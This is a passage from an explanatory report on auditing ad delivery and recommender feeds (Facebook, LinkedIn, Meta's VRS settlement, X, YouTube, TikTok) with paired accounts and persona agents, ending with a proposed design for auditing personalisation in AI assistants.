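The researchers also made pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw a white square but the file still contained the image. When these ads were aimed at all US adults, the audience was about 60 percent men for invisible pictures with a stereotypically male theme and about 45 percent men for those with a stereotypically female theme, much like the results for the visible versions. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and used the result to choose who saw the ads. The software may well have learned from earlier users which images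 men and women tend to respond to.

The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each. The audience for the lumberjack ads was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85 percent female, and for the taxi driver ads it was about 75 percent Black.

Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the figures for race are inferred from location. North Carolina's public voter records list race, and Ali and colleagues used them to build an audience of white voters from the areas around Wilmington and Raleigh, and Black voters from other areas, such as Charlotte and Greensboro. If Facebook reported that someone in Charlotte had seen the ad, the researchers counted that person as Black. They could not classify about 10 percent of the people reached, who were outside all of these areas.

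An ad may do better in Charlotte for reasons unrelated to race. To control for this, the researchers ran each housing ad a second time with the areas reversed. The estimated share of Black users still ranged from 51 percent, for cheap houses to buy, to about 73 percent, for luxury rentals. They ran the job ads on only one version of the audience, so geography might explain part of the racial differences for those ads, but it cannot explain the gender differences.

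Ali and colleagues do not claim that all lumberjack ads reach skewed audiences, or that every skew is discrimination. Facebook could also reply that more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks. This would be a serious defence, because US law allows a preference based on qualifications that a job really requires.

### Jobs that need the same qualifications

Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 audit to answer the defence that men and women see different job ads because their qualifications differ. They paired jobs that require similar qualifications at companies whose existing workforces differ. Domino's and Instacart both need delivery drivers, but 98 percent of Domino's drivers were men, while over half of Instacart's were women. If a platform shows the Instacart ad to relatively more women, qualifications are unlikely to explain the difference, which probably comes from what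 the platform has learned about who already does each job.

The researchers also advertised software engineering jobs at Netflix and Nvidia, because women held 35 percent of technical jobs at Netflix and perhaps as few as 14 percent at Nvidia. For another pair, they advertised sales jobs at Reeds, a jeweller, and Leith, a car dealer. Women made up 62 percent of sales staff in US jewellery shops and 18 percent in car dealerships.

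In February 2021 the researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with a different audience each time, and spent up to $50 per ad. The ads used neutral text and showed company logos or offices, not people. The researchers used the conversion objective for these runs, then repeated the Facebook runs with the reach objective. The table shows how many of the three runs in each case found a significant difference in gender.

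| Job | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software engineer | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sales associate | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The gaps on Facebook were smaller with the reach objective, which asks only for as many people as possible, so an advertiser who asks for applications may add to the skew. But most of the reach runs still showed a significant difference, which makes it hard to blame the advertiser's objective. The one significant result on LinkedIn was close to the threshold and, according to the researchers, in the opposite direction from what they expected.

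To decide whether a difference was significant, they calculated

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women in the two ads' audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of those audiences, and s is the share of women in both together. A Z beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 20.

Whether a difference in ad delivery is statistically significant depends partly on the sample size. In one LinkedIn run of ads for driver jobs, the researchers could assign a gender to 474 views of the Domino's ad, 233 of them by women (49.2 percent), and to 426 views of the Instacart ad, 232 of them by women (54.5 percent). The difference isn't significant (Z = 1.59). With twice as many views and the same percentages, Z would have been 2.25, which is significant. At the actual sample size, the gap had to be about 6.5 percentage points to be significant.

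LinkedIn could therefore have a modest skew that this audit missed, but there was no consistent pattern. With the same audience, the shares of women for the two engineering ads differed by only half a percentage point, and the car dealer's ad drew relatively more women than the jeweller's.

The formula also treats each view as independent. It is equivalent to the chi-squared test, which Tschantz and colleagues found unreliable for ads in a few browsers. The problem is probably smaller here because the views come from hundreds or thousands of people, but a single campaign can still drift as the software learns. A difference in all nine conversion runs on Facebook is therefore more convincing than a large Z in any one of them.

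Ads for jobs that require the same qualifications may still interest men and women differently. Women may click more on ads for Instacart, and Facebook could say that it shows people what interests them. Imana and colleagues answer that the law makes an exception for qualifications but may not make one for what raises engagement.

### Colleges, and what happens when race is a guess

The same team extended the method to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024), which paired for-profit colleges with public ones. Black students made up 25 percent of enrollment at US for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public colleges. There is also evidence that for-profit colleges leave their students with more debt and lower earnings. The researchers chose colleges that offered online degrees and admitted at least about half of their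 applicants, so that location and school grades would matter less.

The researchers ran three pairs of college ads, targeting each pair at two audiences. The second audience swapped the areas that the Black and white voters came from. The for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six runs, and the difference was significant in five. If each run were equally likely to go either way, all six would match the prediction one time in 64. These ads showed a campus or a logo. The gaps grew when the researchers used pictures of students from the colleges' real ads, for example from 7 to 11 percentage points for Strayer University and Colorado State.

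They also tested three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. In one run, the audience for DeVry University's ad was 52 percent Black, compared with 44 percent for Colorado State's. A college that now wants a balanced audience might not get one, and it couldn't find this out from Facebook's reports, which leave out race.

Imana and colleagues acknowledge that the paired colleges may differ in other ways, such as how well known they are. They judge the results by disparate impact, a legal standard based on whether outcomes differ by race, regardless of the reason. Once an auditor has shown a difference, the platform has to justify it. An outsider can realistically meet a standard like this without seeing the algorithm's inputs.

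Only a few US states publish voter lists that include race. Elsewhere, an auditor might have to infer it, often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested BISG on 100,000 North Carolina voters. They labelled people as Black if the estimated probability was above 50 percent. Of the people given that label, 47 percent were white and 3 percent belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14 percent were Black.

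Errors like these hide a skew. Suppose a platform shows a neutral ad equally to everyone, but shows a job ad to Black people at 0.8 times the normal rate and to everyone else at 1.2 times. If half the targeted audience is Black and the labels are correct, 50 percent of the people who see the neutral ad are Black, compared with 40 percent for the job ad. With the error rates above, the job ad's figure appears to be about 47 percent. The gap shrinks from ten points to about three, and with about 650 people per ad it would no longer be statistically significant.

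The researchers prove that, under their model, wrong labels can shrink a gap but cannot create one. If the platform treats everyone equally, the errors affect both ads in the same way and cancel out. An auditor using inferred labels can therefore be more confident in finding a gap than in finding none. The proof assumes that the platform treats a mislabelled person like anyone else of the same true race, which may not hold if its software also relies on neighbourhood.

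An auditor who knows the error rates can estimate the true totals from the reported ones. In simulations, this correction recovered skews that the uncorrected test missed. Imana and colleagues did not try it on real ads, where the true skew is unknown. Labelling people only when the probability is above 70 percent also reduces errors, cutting the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47 to 38 percent. But it leaves out people whose names say little about their race, so the auditor needs a longer initial list.

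### The settlement with Meta

In March 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook over discriminatory advertising. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system played a part. The paired ads in Ali and colleagues' audit provided some evidence that it did, and they became a starting point for a US Department of Justice case against Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta settled in 2022 and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. It launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS) in January 2023 and voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads later that year.

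VRS compares each group's share of an ad's views with a baseline, the group's share of all ad views on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days among people eligible to see that ad. The settlement defines the ad's variance as half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If women make up 50 percent of the baseline but 60 percent of the ad's views, and men 50 and 40 percent, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 percent. This means a tenth of the ad's views would have to move from women to men to match the baseline.

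VRS reduces the variance by changing bids. An ad's value in Meta's auction is

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

VRS multiplies the bid by a number that makes the ad more likely to win when showing it to a viewer would bring the percentages closer to the baseline, and less likely otherwise. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires the variance to be below 10 percent in 91.7 percent of ads for gender and 81 percent for race. Meta estimates race with BISG, using the same 50 percent threshold that produced many errors in North Carolina.

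Guidehouse, a consulting firm paid by Meta, checks whether Meta complies. It works from totals that Meta supplies and runs no test ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) did run test ads for *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, in which they also criticise the terms.

One problem is that the settlement counts views rather than people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its variance is zero against a baseline split evenly between men and women. Another is that every ad counts equally, regardless of size. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, though Imana and colleagues do not show that it does.

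To test VRS itself, the researchers ran the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad and once without the label. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so they put the label on ads for other things, including a hair product, golf, two universities and insurance. They ran 36 pairs at $20 per ad, using half to measure race and half to measure gender.

VRS did what the settlement required. Without the label, the variance for race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs. With the label, it was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The variance for gender was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 pairs without the label, so there was less to correct.

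These figures depend on an estimated baseline, because only Meta knows the true one. The researchers used the labelled ads' average result as the baseline, which is somewhat circular, since those ads are bound to lie near their own average. But they also estimated how many people of each race and gender Meta had matched to accounts and got almost the same percentages, so the conclusion is probably sound.

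But the labelled ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 percent. With a fixed budget, these are largely the same finding. In four of six runs with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw it less. A housing ad with a more balanced but smaller audience could give both groups fewer chances to find a home.

This comparison is less tightly controlled than the earlier ones. The researchers gave the two copies separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, but those audiences may have faced different rival advertisers. The researchers also inferred from public statements that the housing label turns VRS on. If the label changes anything else about delivery, the measured effect of VRS would include that change.

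VRS seemed to do much less for job and credit ads, where the settlement does not bind Meta, than for housing ads. The hair-product ad reached an audience that was 60 to 65 percent Black with no label, 55 to 60 percent Black with the job or credit label, and about 43 to 44 percent Black with the housing label. This is only one ad, run on three audiences, but it is a reason to doubt that extending VRS to job and credit ads gave them the same protection. VRS did not cover education ads. It was already in use when the college ads ran, between April 2023 and April 2024, but it did not apply to them.

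Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, dividing the $20 budget equally among four separate campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did, so balancing delivery does not seem to require a smaller audience. Most advertisers could not do this themselves, because they don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes. The paper does not include a response from Meta.

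### What the auditor needs

A paired-ads audit requires a platform that sells ads to the auditor, accepts a list of people as the audience, and reports who saw each ad. The cost is moderate, at close to $5,000 for the 2021 job-ad audit and up to $13,000 for a study of political ads on Facebook.

These audits are often limited by what the platform reports about who saw an ad. LinkedIn does not break down views by gender, so Imana and colleagues targeted men in some counties and women in others, then used the county to infer each viewer's gender. LinkedIn also hides the location when two or fewer people in a county have seen the ad, so they could not infer gender for between 31 and 43 percent of the views in one set of runs. If Facebook stopped reporting location, outsiders could no longer use this method to test for race. An auditor who wanted to run paired ads in ChatGPT would need similar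 reports from OpenAI. Nobody can buy an audience for an ordinary post in a feed or a sentence in a chatbot's answer, so auditing those means going back to synthetic accounts or recruiting real users.

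## Does the method work on recommender feeds that learn from every click?

AdFisher's accounts never clicked on ads, so the ads an account saw were unlikely to affect the ones it saw later. Feeds are harder to test because each reaction to a post affects which posts come next. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) call this the loop effect in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*.

Two identical accounts may have very different feeds after a week if only one of them happens to get a football clip in its first minute and likes it. An auditor therefore needs many accounts in each group, not just many posts from each account.

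The loop also makes it hard to change only one thing at a time. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a feed treats older users differently. She gives half of her accounts a birth year of 1960 and the other half 2000. To make the accounts realistic, she has the older ones like political posts and the younger ones like music posts. If the older accounts then get more political posts, she can't tell whether the feed responded to their age or to their likes.

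### Separating the profile from the behaviour

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, argue that most audits of feeds have this problem, and they set it out formally. The signal S is an attribute that the platform can see or infer, such as a declared age. The behaviour policy π is the fixed rule or prompt that decides how an account reacts to each post. The feed picks each post using the signal and the account's history so far, and the policy then picks a reaction, which becomes part of the history. The outcome Y summarises everything the account saw, for example as the share of posts that were political. The quantity they want to estimate is

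Δπ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

where E means the average over many accounts, and s₁ and s₀ are two values of the signal, such as two ages. The policy is the same in both terms. In the usual comparison it changes along with the signal:

E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀]

Adding and subtracting E[Y | S = s₀, π₁] splits the usual comparison into the effect of the signal, Δπ₁(s₁, s₀), and the effect of the behaviour, E[Y | S = s₀, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀]. Suppose accounts that like politics get 40 percent political posts and accounts that like music get 15 percent, whatever their age. The auditor in the example would find a gap of 25 percentage points between old and young, even though the feed ignores age.

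Accounts that follow the same policy can still build up different histories. If a feed shows older accounts slightly more politics on the first day, they will like more political posts, and the feed may then show them more still. Δπ includes this knock-on effect. That seems right, since real users would experience it too, but it means the size of Δπ depends on the policy. Accounts that ignored every political post might show almost no effect of age on the same feed.

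### The experiment on X

Morosini and colleagues tested the approach on X with 14 personas, which are written descriptions of fictional users. They drew each persona's age, gender, race, education and city from US population statistics, and its politics from a Pew Research Center typology that sorts Americans into nine groups by their political values. Eight personas leaned left and six leaned right.

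GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, was prompted to imagine being this person. For every post, the model received the text, the author, any picture, and the numbers of likes, reposts and replies. It then chose to like the post, ignore it, follow its author or read the replies, and a program carried out the choice in a browser.

The researchers planned to give each persona 80 accounts and split them at random into four groups of 20. One group kept the persona's own details. In each of the others, they changed one signal: the birth date given at registration, the gender suggested by the display name, or the state suggested by the network address. They did not change the prompt, so an account could have a 70-year-old's birth date and still behave like a 35-year-old. X had the birth date, but nobody outside the company can confirm that it infers gender from names.

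The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election, and saw over 200,000 posts. Each was scheduled for eight daily sessions of about ten minutes, half on the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm compiles, and half on the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

The headline figure of 1,120 accounts is the number planned, but many failed X's verification at sign-up. Only 826 ran, or about 15 per group instead of 20, and half of those were active for 12 days or fewer. Since the accounts in a group were interchangeable copies, these losses probably didn't bias the comparison, but they made it less sensitive. The policy seemed to stay fixed, as accounts reacted to 62.5 to 63.7 percent of posts in all four conditions.

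### What the algorithm added

The researchers first compared the two feeds that the same accounts saw. They measured how much more common each type of post was in For You than in Following:

amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

"Polarising" posts set social groups against each other in moral terms, and "high-reach" posts come from authors with more followers than the median. An asterisk marks a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero.

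| Type of post | Share of Following | Amplification, all personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2%* | +18.1%* | +8.7%* |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3%* | +22.3%* | +24.5%* |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0%* |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2%* | +80.3%* | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3%* | +36.9%* | +25.8%* |
| High-reach | 64.5% | +3.4% | −11.0%* | +38.4%* |

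These are relative changes. In absolute terms, toxic posts rose from 3.9 percent of the feed to about 5.4 percent, while political posts rose more, from 38 to about 43 percent. Ranking explains only part of the difference, because For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

The most striking gap is in toxic posts, which For You amplified by 80 percent for left-leaning personas and not at all for right-leaning ones. X could learn a persona's politics only from its behaviour, so the gap is mostly an effect of the policy, not of a declared attribute. The gap may also partly reflect how GPT-4o played the roles. The accounts opened the replies under 57 percent of posts and liked only 6 percent. If the left-leaning personas opened the replies under posts that angered them, X may have counted that as interest. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because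 they come from resampling whole personas and only six leaned right.

The results also depended on how long the accounts had been running. On the accounts' first day, left-leaning posts were 21.7 percent less common in For You than in Following. After a week the gap was 6.2 percent, which was no longer significant, and it changed little after that. Auditors who stopped after one day would have reported that X suppressed left-leaning posts in general.

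### Did age, gender and location matter?

Morosini and colleagues estimated Δπ with a simpler measure they call the algorithmic lift, which is the share of a type of post in For You minus its share in Following. They compared accounts with the same persona and averaged over all 14.

The three signals and six types of post gave 18 average effects, two of which were significant before correction for the number of tests. An older declared age raised the lift for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.031), and a more urban state lowered the lift for polarising posts by 1.6 points (p = 0.024). Neither remained significant after correction. Most estimates were fairly precise, so the lack of an average effect is informative. For example, the confidence interval for the effect of a male name on political posts runs from −1.5 to +3.3 points, so X probably did not change their share by much more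 than three points because of the name.

The averages could hide effects that go in opposite directions for different personas, so the researchers also estimated each effect separately for each persona, which gave 14 × 3 × 6 = 252 estimates. Of these, 26 were significant at the 5 percent level, about double the 12.6 expected by chance. For each type of post, they also ran a joint test of the hypothesis that all 42 of its effects were zero. All six tests rejected it, with p-values from 0.022 down to less than 0.001. The researchers conclude that X responds to demographic signals differently depending on the persona, though they call this analysis exploratory.

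If the 252 estimates were independent, 26 or more would be significant by chance only about once in 2,300 experiments. But they overlap heavily. Each persona's three treatments share one baseline group, so if those 15 or so accounts happened to see unusual posts, all three comparisons could come out significant together. The types of post overlap too, since every right-leaning post is also political. If all six types rose and fell together, there would effectively be only 42 tests, and 26 significant estimates would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. The true figure is somewhere between that and the 3.9 standard deviations for independent estimates.

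The joint tests are better evidence because they allow for the shared baseline groups, but they rely on a type of standard error that tends to be too small when each group has so few accounts. If the real false-positive rate were 8 percent instead of 5, chance alone would produce about 20 significant estimates. Morosini and colleagues do not report a permutation test that reshuffles the conditions among accounts with the same persona. Such a test would deal with both problems, since the reshuffled data would contain the same overlaps.

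Even if some of the effects are real, X may not be treating different kinds of people differently. The joint tests check whether every effect is zero, not whether the effects are the same for every persona. The personas also received different treatments. One moved from Alabama to Illinois and another from Florida to Colorado; one aged from its thirties or forties to over 65, while another became younger. A feed that used a single rule for everyone, such as adding posts popular in the user's state, could produce the same mixed results. One persona "moved" from California to California, so X probably saw no change of state, and any location effect for that persona is likely a false positive.

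The individual estimates are also imprecise. Judging by the group sizes, an effect on political posts for a single persona would need to be roughly nine percentage points to be statistically significant, but the average lift for such posts was only about five. Estimates that reach significance under these conditions usually overstate the true effect. Overall, the results are moderate evidence that X used at least one of the three signals for some accounts, and weak evidence about which signal it used or for which accounts.

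### What other audits of feeds hold fixed

Other researchers have dealt with the loop in different ways. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) ran 100,000 accounts on a simple script. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) had accounts replay the viewing histories of real people.

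Two audits of TikTok come from AI-Auditology, a project at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia. They are *The DSA's Blind Spot*, which paired accounts of teenagers and young adults, and *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026). Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) carried out a third TikTok audit, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

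| Audit | What differs between accounts | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues, YouTube | Political slant of the first 100 videos | Rule of always watching the next recommended video |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, YouTube | Whether the account goes on copying a real person or starts following recommendations | The first 60 videos |
| Pecher and colleagues, TikTok | Topic and opinion that the account likes | Rule for reacting to a match; age range |
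| *The DSA's Blind Spot*, TikTok | Declared age, within each pair | Interest, gender, country, time and rule for reacting |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, TikTok | Slant of the first videos; US state | Watching what the feed offers |
| Morosini and colleagues, X | Declared age, gender or location | Prompt that decides every reaction |

Most of these audits study the effect of behaviour. In an especially clear case, *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 accounts, all registered as men between 30 and 40, that differed only in their viewing. This kind of audit can show that a feed reacts to what people watch, but it can't show whether the feed also reacts to details they declare, such as age and gender.

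### Scripts and real histories on YouTube

Haroon and colleagues trained each account on 100 videos from one of five political categories, playing each video for 30 seconds. They recorded the homepage and then had the account follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times. The first video on the homepage was very left-wing for 58 percent of the accounts trained on very left-wing videos, and very right-wing for 65.5 percent of those trained on very right-wing videos.

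Following the trail did not make the videos much more extreme. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average slant of the matching videos for the very right-wing accounts went from 0.77 to 0.79. With so many accounts, even a change this small is statistically significant. Haroon and colleagues wrote in their 2022 preprint that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content", but in the published version they say the increases in extremity are not meaningful. They do report that the share of recommendations from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth.

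A script like this makes the policy completely clear, but few people watch whatever comes next 20 times in a row. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also object that if an account follows the recommendations to partisan videos, the recommender is to blame only if the same user would have watched less partisan ones without it. The script doesn't show what that user would have watched without the recommender.

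To fill this gap, the researchers took 125 viewing histories from a panel of US internet users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations: one chose the top recommendation, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage. For people who watched centrist videos, the four accounts differed little. For heavy viewers of far-right videos, the accounts that followed recommendations saw clearly less partisan videos than the one that copied the person.

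In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a centrist person's videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but made no difference in the sidebar. An auditor who reuses an account for a new test should therefore probably clear its history first, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did.

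They conclude that people's own preferences matter more than the algorithm, which if anything has a moderating effect. This may go slightly too far. The real histories come from people who used YouTube with its recommendations switched on, so some of what the study counts as preference may result from earlier recommendations. The experiment does show that someone with that history would have seen less partisan videos by following YouTube's recommendations from then on. That is compatible with the scripted audit, since recommendations can match a user's politics and still be milder than what the user would pick.

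### Rules and labels on TikTok

The AI-Auditology accounts fall between a script and a persona. As KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) explains, a language model only labels each video, and a fixed rule then determines what the account does. If the label matches the account's interest, the account watches the whole video, likes it and bookmarks it; otherwise it skips the video. The model's labels can therefore be checked against human judgement, and on 350 hand-labelled videos they matched the human topic labels at least 95 percent of the time. The labelling has to be quick, because even a short delay on a 10-second video can look like interest.

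Pecher and colleagues used this tool to run 68 accounts. In one part of the study, they trained eight accounts on each of four topics and then let them also like any cooking videos that came up. Over 15 days, the US politics accounts received 5,117 videos on their topic. The flat-earth accounts received 735, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate change accounts 6, while cooking videos gradually took over their feeds.

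Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They argue that popularity can't be the whole explanation, because hashtags about vaccines are about as widely used as those about US politics. But the audit's rule for which videos to like may have contributed a lot. Each like on a recipe signalled to TikTok to show more recipes, and accounts that skipped them might have kept getting vaccine videos for longer. The experiment would need a group of such accounts to separate suppression from the effect of the accounts' own likes.

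*The DSA's Blind Spot* comes closest to Morosini and colleagues' design, because both accounts in a pair followed the same rule. The EU's Digital Services Act bans ads based on profiling when a platform knows that the user is a minor, but the ban covers only ads that someone pays the platform to show. The study therefore separated these formal ads from videos in which influencers or brands promote products themselves. It measured the profiling effect as the share of an account's ads that matched its interest, minus the share on that topic for same-age accounts with other interests. For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 92 percent of the promotional videos were about beauty, compared with 6 percent for the other minors, an effect of 86 percentage points.

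| | Formal ads | Promotional videos |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10 to 16 points | 60 to 87 points |
| Minors | Too few ads to tell | 84 to 93 points |

The minors got 28 formal ads between them in ten days, compared with over 500 for the adults. The paper emphasises that profiling of minors through promotional videos was five to eight times stronger than profiling of adults through formal ads. But profiling of adults through promotional videos was also very strong, so the main contrast is between promotional videos and formal ads rather than between minors and adults. TikTok apparently picks promotional videos much as it picks any others, and the accounts had liked every video on their topic.

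These results come from only six accounts, in three pairs, after the researchers dropped a fourth pair because its political videos were too hard to label. The significance tests treat each ad as independent, the same mistake that produced false alarms in the early ad studies. With three pairs there are only eight ways to assign the ages, so a permutation test of the effect of age could not give a p-value below 1/8. The beauty pair also showed the opposite pattern on formal ads, with 21 for the minor and 6 for the adult. The accounts' interests had large effects that are hard to attribute to chance, but the evidence on the effect of age is weak.

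Ibrahim and colleagues had far more data, from 323 week-long runs during the 2024 US election campaign. Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5 percent more content that matched their side than accounts trained on Democratic ones. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5 percent more content from the opposing side than the Republican ones, most of it attacking Democrats. The researchers found no significant difference in how often TikTok recommended political videos across the states from which the accounts appeared to connect. Likes, views and follower counts did not explain the partisan gap, and they could not determine the mechanism behind it.

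In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Four accounts that liked left-wing and right-wing videos equally received mostly left-wing ones. The two audits ran more than a year apart and used different policies, so neither refutes the other. Findings about feeds can go out of date as easily as findings about job ads, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that current events may have influenced their result.

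### Do the personas have to behave like people?

One objection to the X experiment is that GPT-4o does not behave like a human user. Its accounts reacted to 63 percent of posts, although the prompt asked for a reaction to only one in five. The model evaluated each post with no memory of earlier ones, so repetition of a subject could not make it less likely to react. The time an account spent on a post depended on the model's processing time, whereas a person spends longer on posts that interest them.

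Morosini and colleagues reply that the personas don't need to imitate people faithfully. They need only follow a fixed policy and be realistic enough to set off personalisation. Any bias that the model adds equally to both groups cancels when a persona is compared with itself. If h(s) is the outcome for a real person with signal s, and the model adds a constant error b, then

[h(s₁) + b] − [h(s₀) + b] = h(s₁) − h(s₀)

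This works only if b is the same for both values of the signal, and the loop can make it differ. Suppose X shows accounts with an older birth date two extra angry posts in every hundred. A person might ignore them, and the difference would stay at two. GPT-4o might open the replies each time, so X would show more angry posts and the difference could grow to six, even though the prompt is identical in both groups.

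The reply is therefore strong when the question is whether a platform uses a signal. If two groups of accounts follow the same policy, differ only in that signal, and reliably get different posts, the signal caused the difference, even if the policy is odd. The reply is much weaker on how large the effect would be for real people, or even on its direction. And if the personas show no effect, there may still be one on real people, since they may react to posts that the model ignores.

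Bias does not cancel between personas either. GPT-4o may exaggerate a progressive persona more than a conservative one, and the gap in toxic posts between left and right would include that difference. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the model's habits may also have affected how much For You amplified each type of post. Scripted accounts have the same weakness, although the habits are easy to see in a script.

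An auditor could measure how much the policy matters by running the same treatments with two policies, for example GPT-4o and a fixed rule like the one used on TikTok. If accounts with an older birth date saw more toxic posts under both policies, GPT-4o's habits would be an unlikely explanation. This would take twice as many accounts, and the experiment on X already had too few to answer its most interesting question.

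## How would the experiment be run on an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is easier to audit than a feed in one respect, because the auditor writes every message. Two accounts can send exactly the same words, and no language model has to play the part of a user. The main difficulty is comparing the outputs, which are paragraphs of advice rather than lists of ads.

Each part of the ad experiment has a counterpart in an audit of an AI assistant. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant advises older users more often than younger ones to pay for help. She opens new accounts and has the assistant remember that the user is 71 in half of them and 31 in the other half. Then she asks the same 25 questions in every account, such as how to speed up a laptop or dispute a parking fine.

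| Part | Ad audit with AdFisher | Audit of an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A browser with no history | A new account |
| Treatment | A setting, or visits to a list of websites | One fact about the user, delivered by one route |
| Output | Up to 50 ads | Free-text answers to 25 questions |
| Test statistic | Count of certain ads, or a classifier's accuracy | Count of certain options, a judge's scores, or a classifier's accuracy |
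| Labels to reshuffle | Those of browsers within a block | Those of accounts within a block |

The account is the experimental unit for the same reason the browser was. All 25 answers in an account draw on one memory, so anything odd the assistant happens to store there can affect all of them.

### Delivering the profile

An assistant can learn a user's age in several ways, and each makes for a slightly different experiment.

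| Route | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | Writes "I'm 71" in each question | Tests the wording of the question, not a stored profile |
| Name | Enters a name in the account or its custom instructions | A name can suggest age, gender and race all at once |
| Stored memory | Asks the assistant to remember the age | The assistant may reword the fact or store more than she asked |
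| Past chats | Holds scripted conversations in which only the age differs | The assistant's replies differ and become part of the history |
| Location | Connects from another place | Local shops and prices may justify different answers |

She should use only one route in each experiment. If she gives an account both an older-sounding name and a stored age, she won't be able to tell which of them caused a difference in the answers. She can, however, run the experiment twice with different routes and compare the results. If "I'm 71" changes the answers when it is in the question but not when it is in memory, the assistant probably isn't using its memory for that kind of question.

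Both groups of accounts need a stored fact of the same form. If the auditor compared accounts whose stored fact gives the user's age as 71 with accounts that had no memory, any difference might come from having a stored fact rather than from the age itself.

Everything else in the profile has to stay the same, which is hard to ensure if a language model writes the profiles. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, built a tool that lets people test their theories about online ads. A model writes several versions of a persona, each differing "mainly" in one attribute, and adds details such as a weekly schedule and a browsing history. Experts found the personas consistent and credible, with some stereotyping. But a model that changes a persona's age from 31 to 71 may well change the job and hobbies too. A template is safer, such as the persona prompt that Morosini and colleagues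 used on X, which had a slot for each attribute. An auditor could write memories from a similar template, changing only one slot.

The assistant may also take time to store the profile. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), an audit of how chatbots handle dead users' data, gave its test accounts a fake name, age, country, hobbies and credit card number, then waited a day before asking any questions. That seems wise for an assistant that updates its memory in the background. The auditor should check whether the assistant stored the age, but only after the last test question, because asking "How old am I?" could affect later answers. If the assistant didn't store the age for some accounts, the auditor should still keep them in the main analysis. Dropping them could undo the random assignment, since the assistant may store one age more reliably than the other.

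### Chance, memory and silent updates

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same user can ask the same question twice and get different advice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that the probabilities used to pick the words can also vary. When GPT-4.1 received the same prompt repeatedly, its probabilities for the first word of the answer changed between requests.

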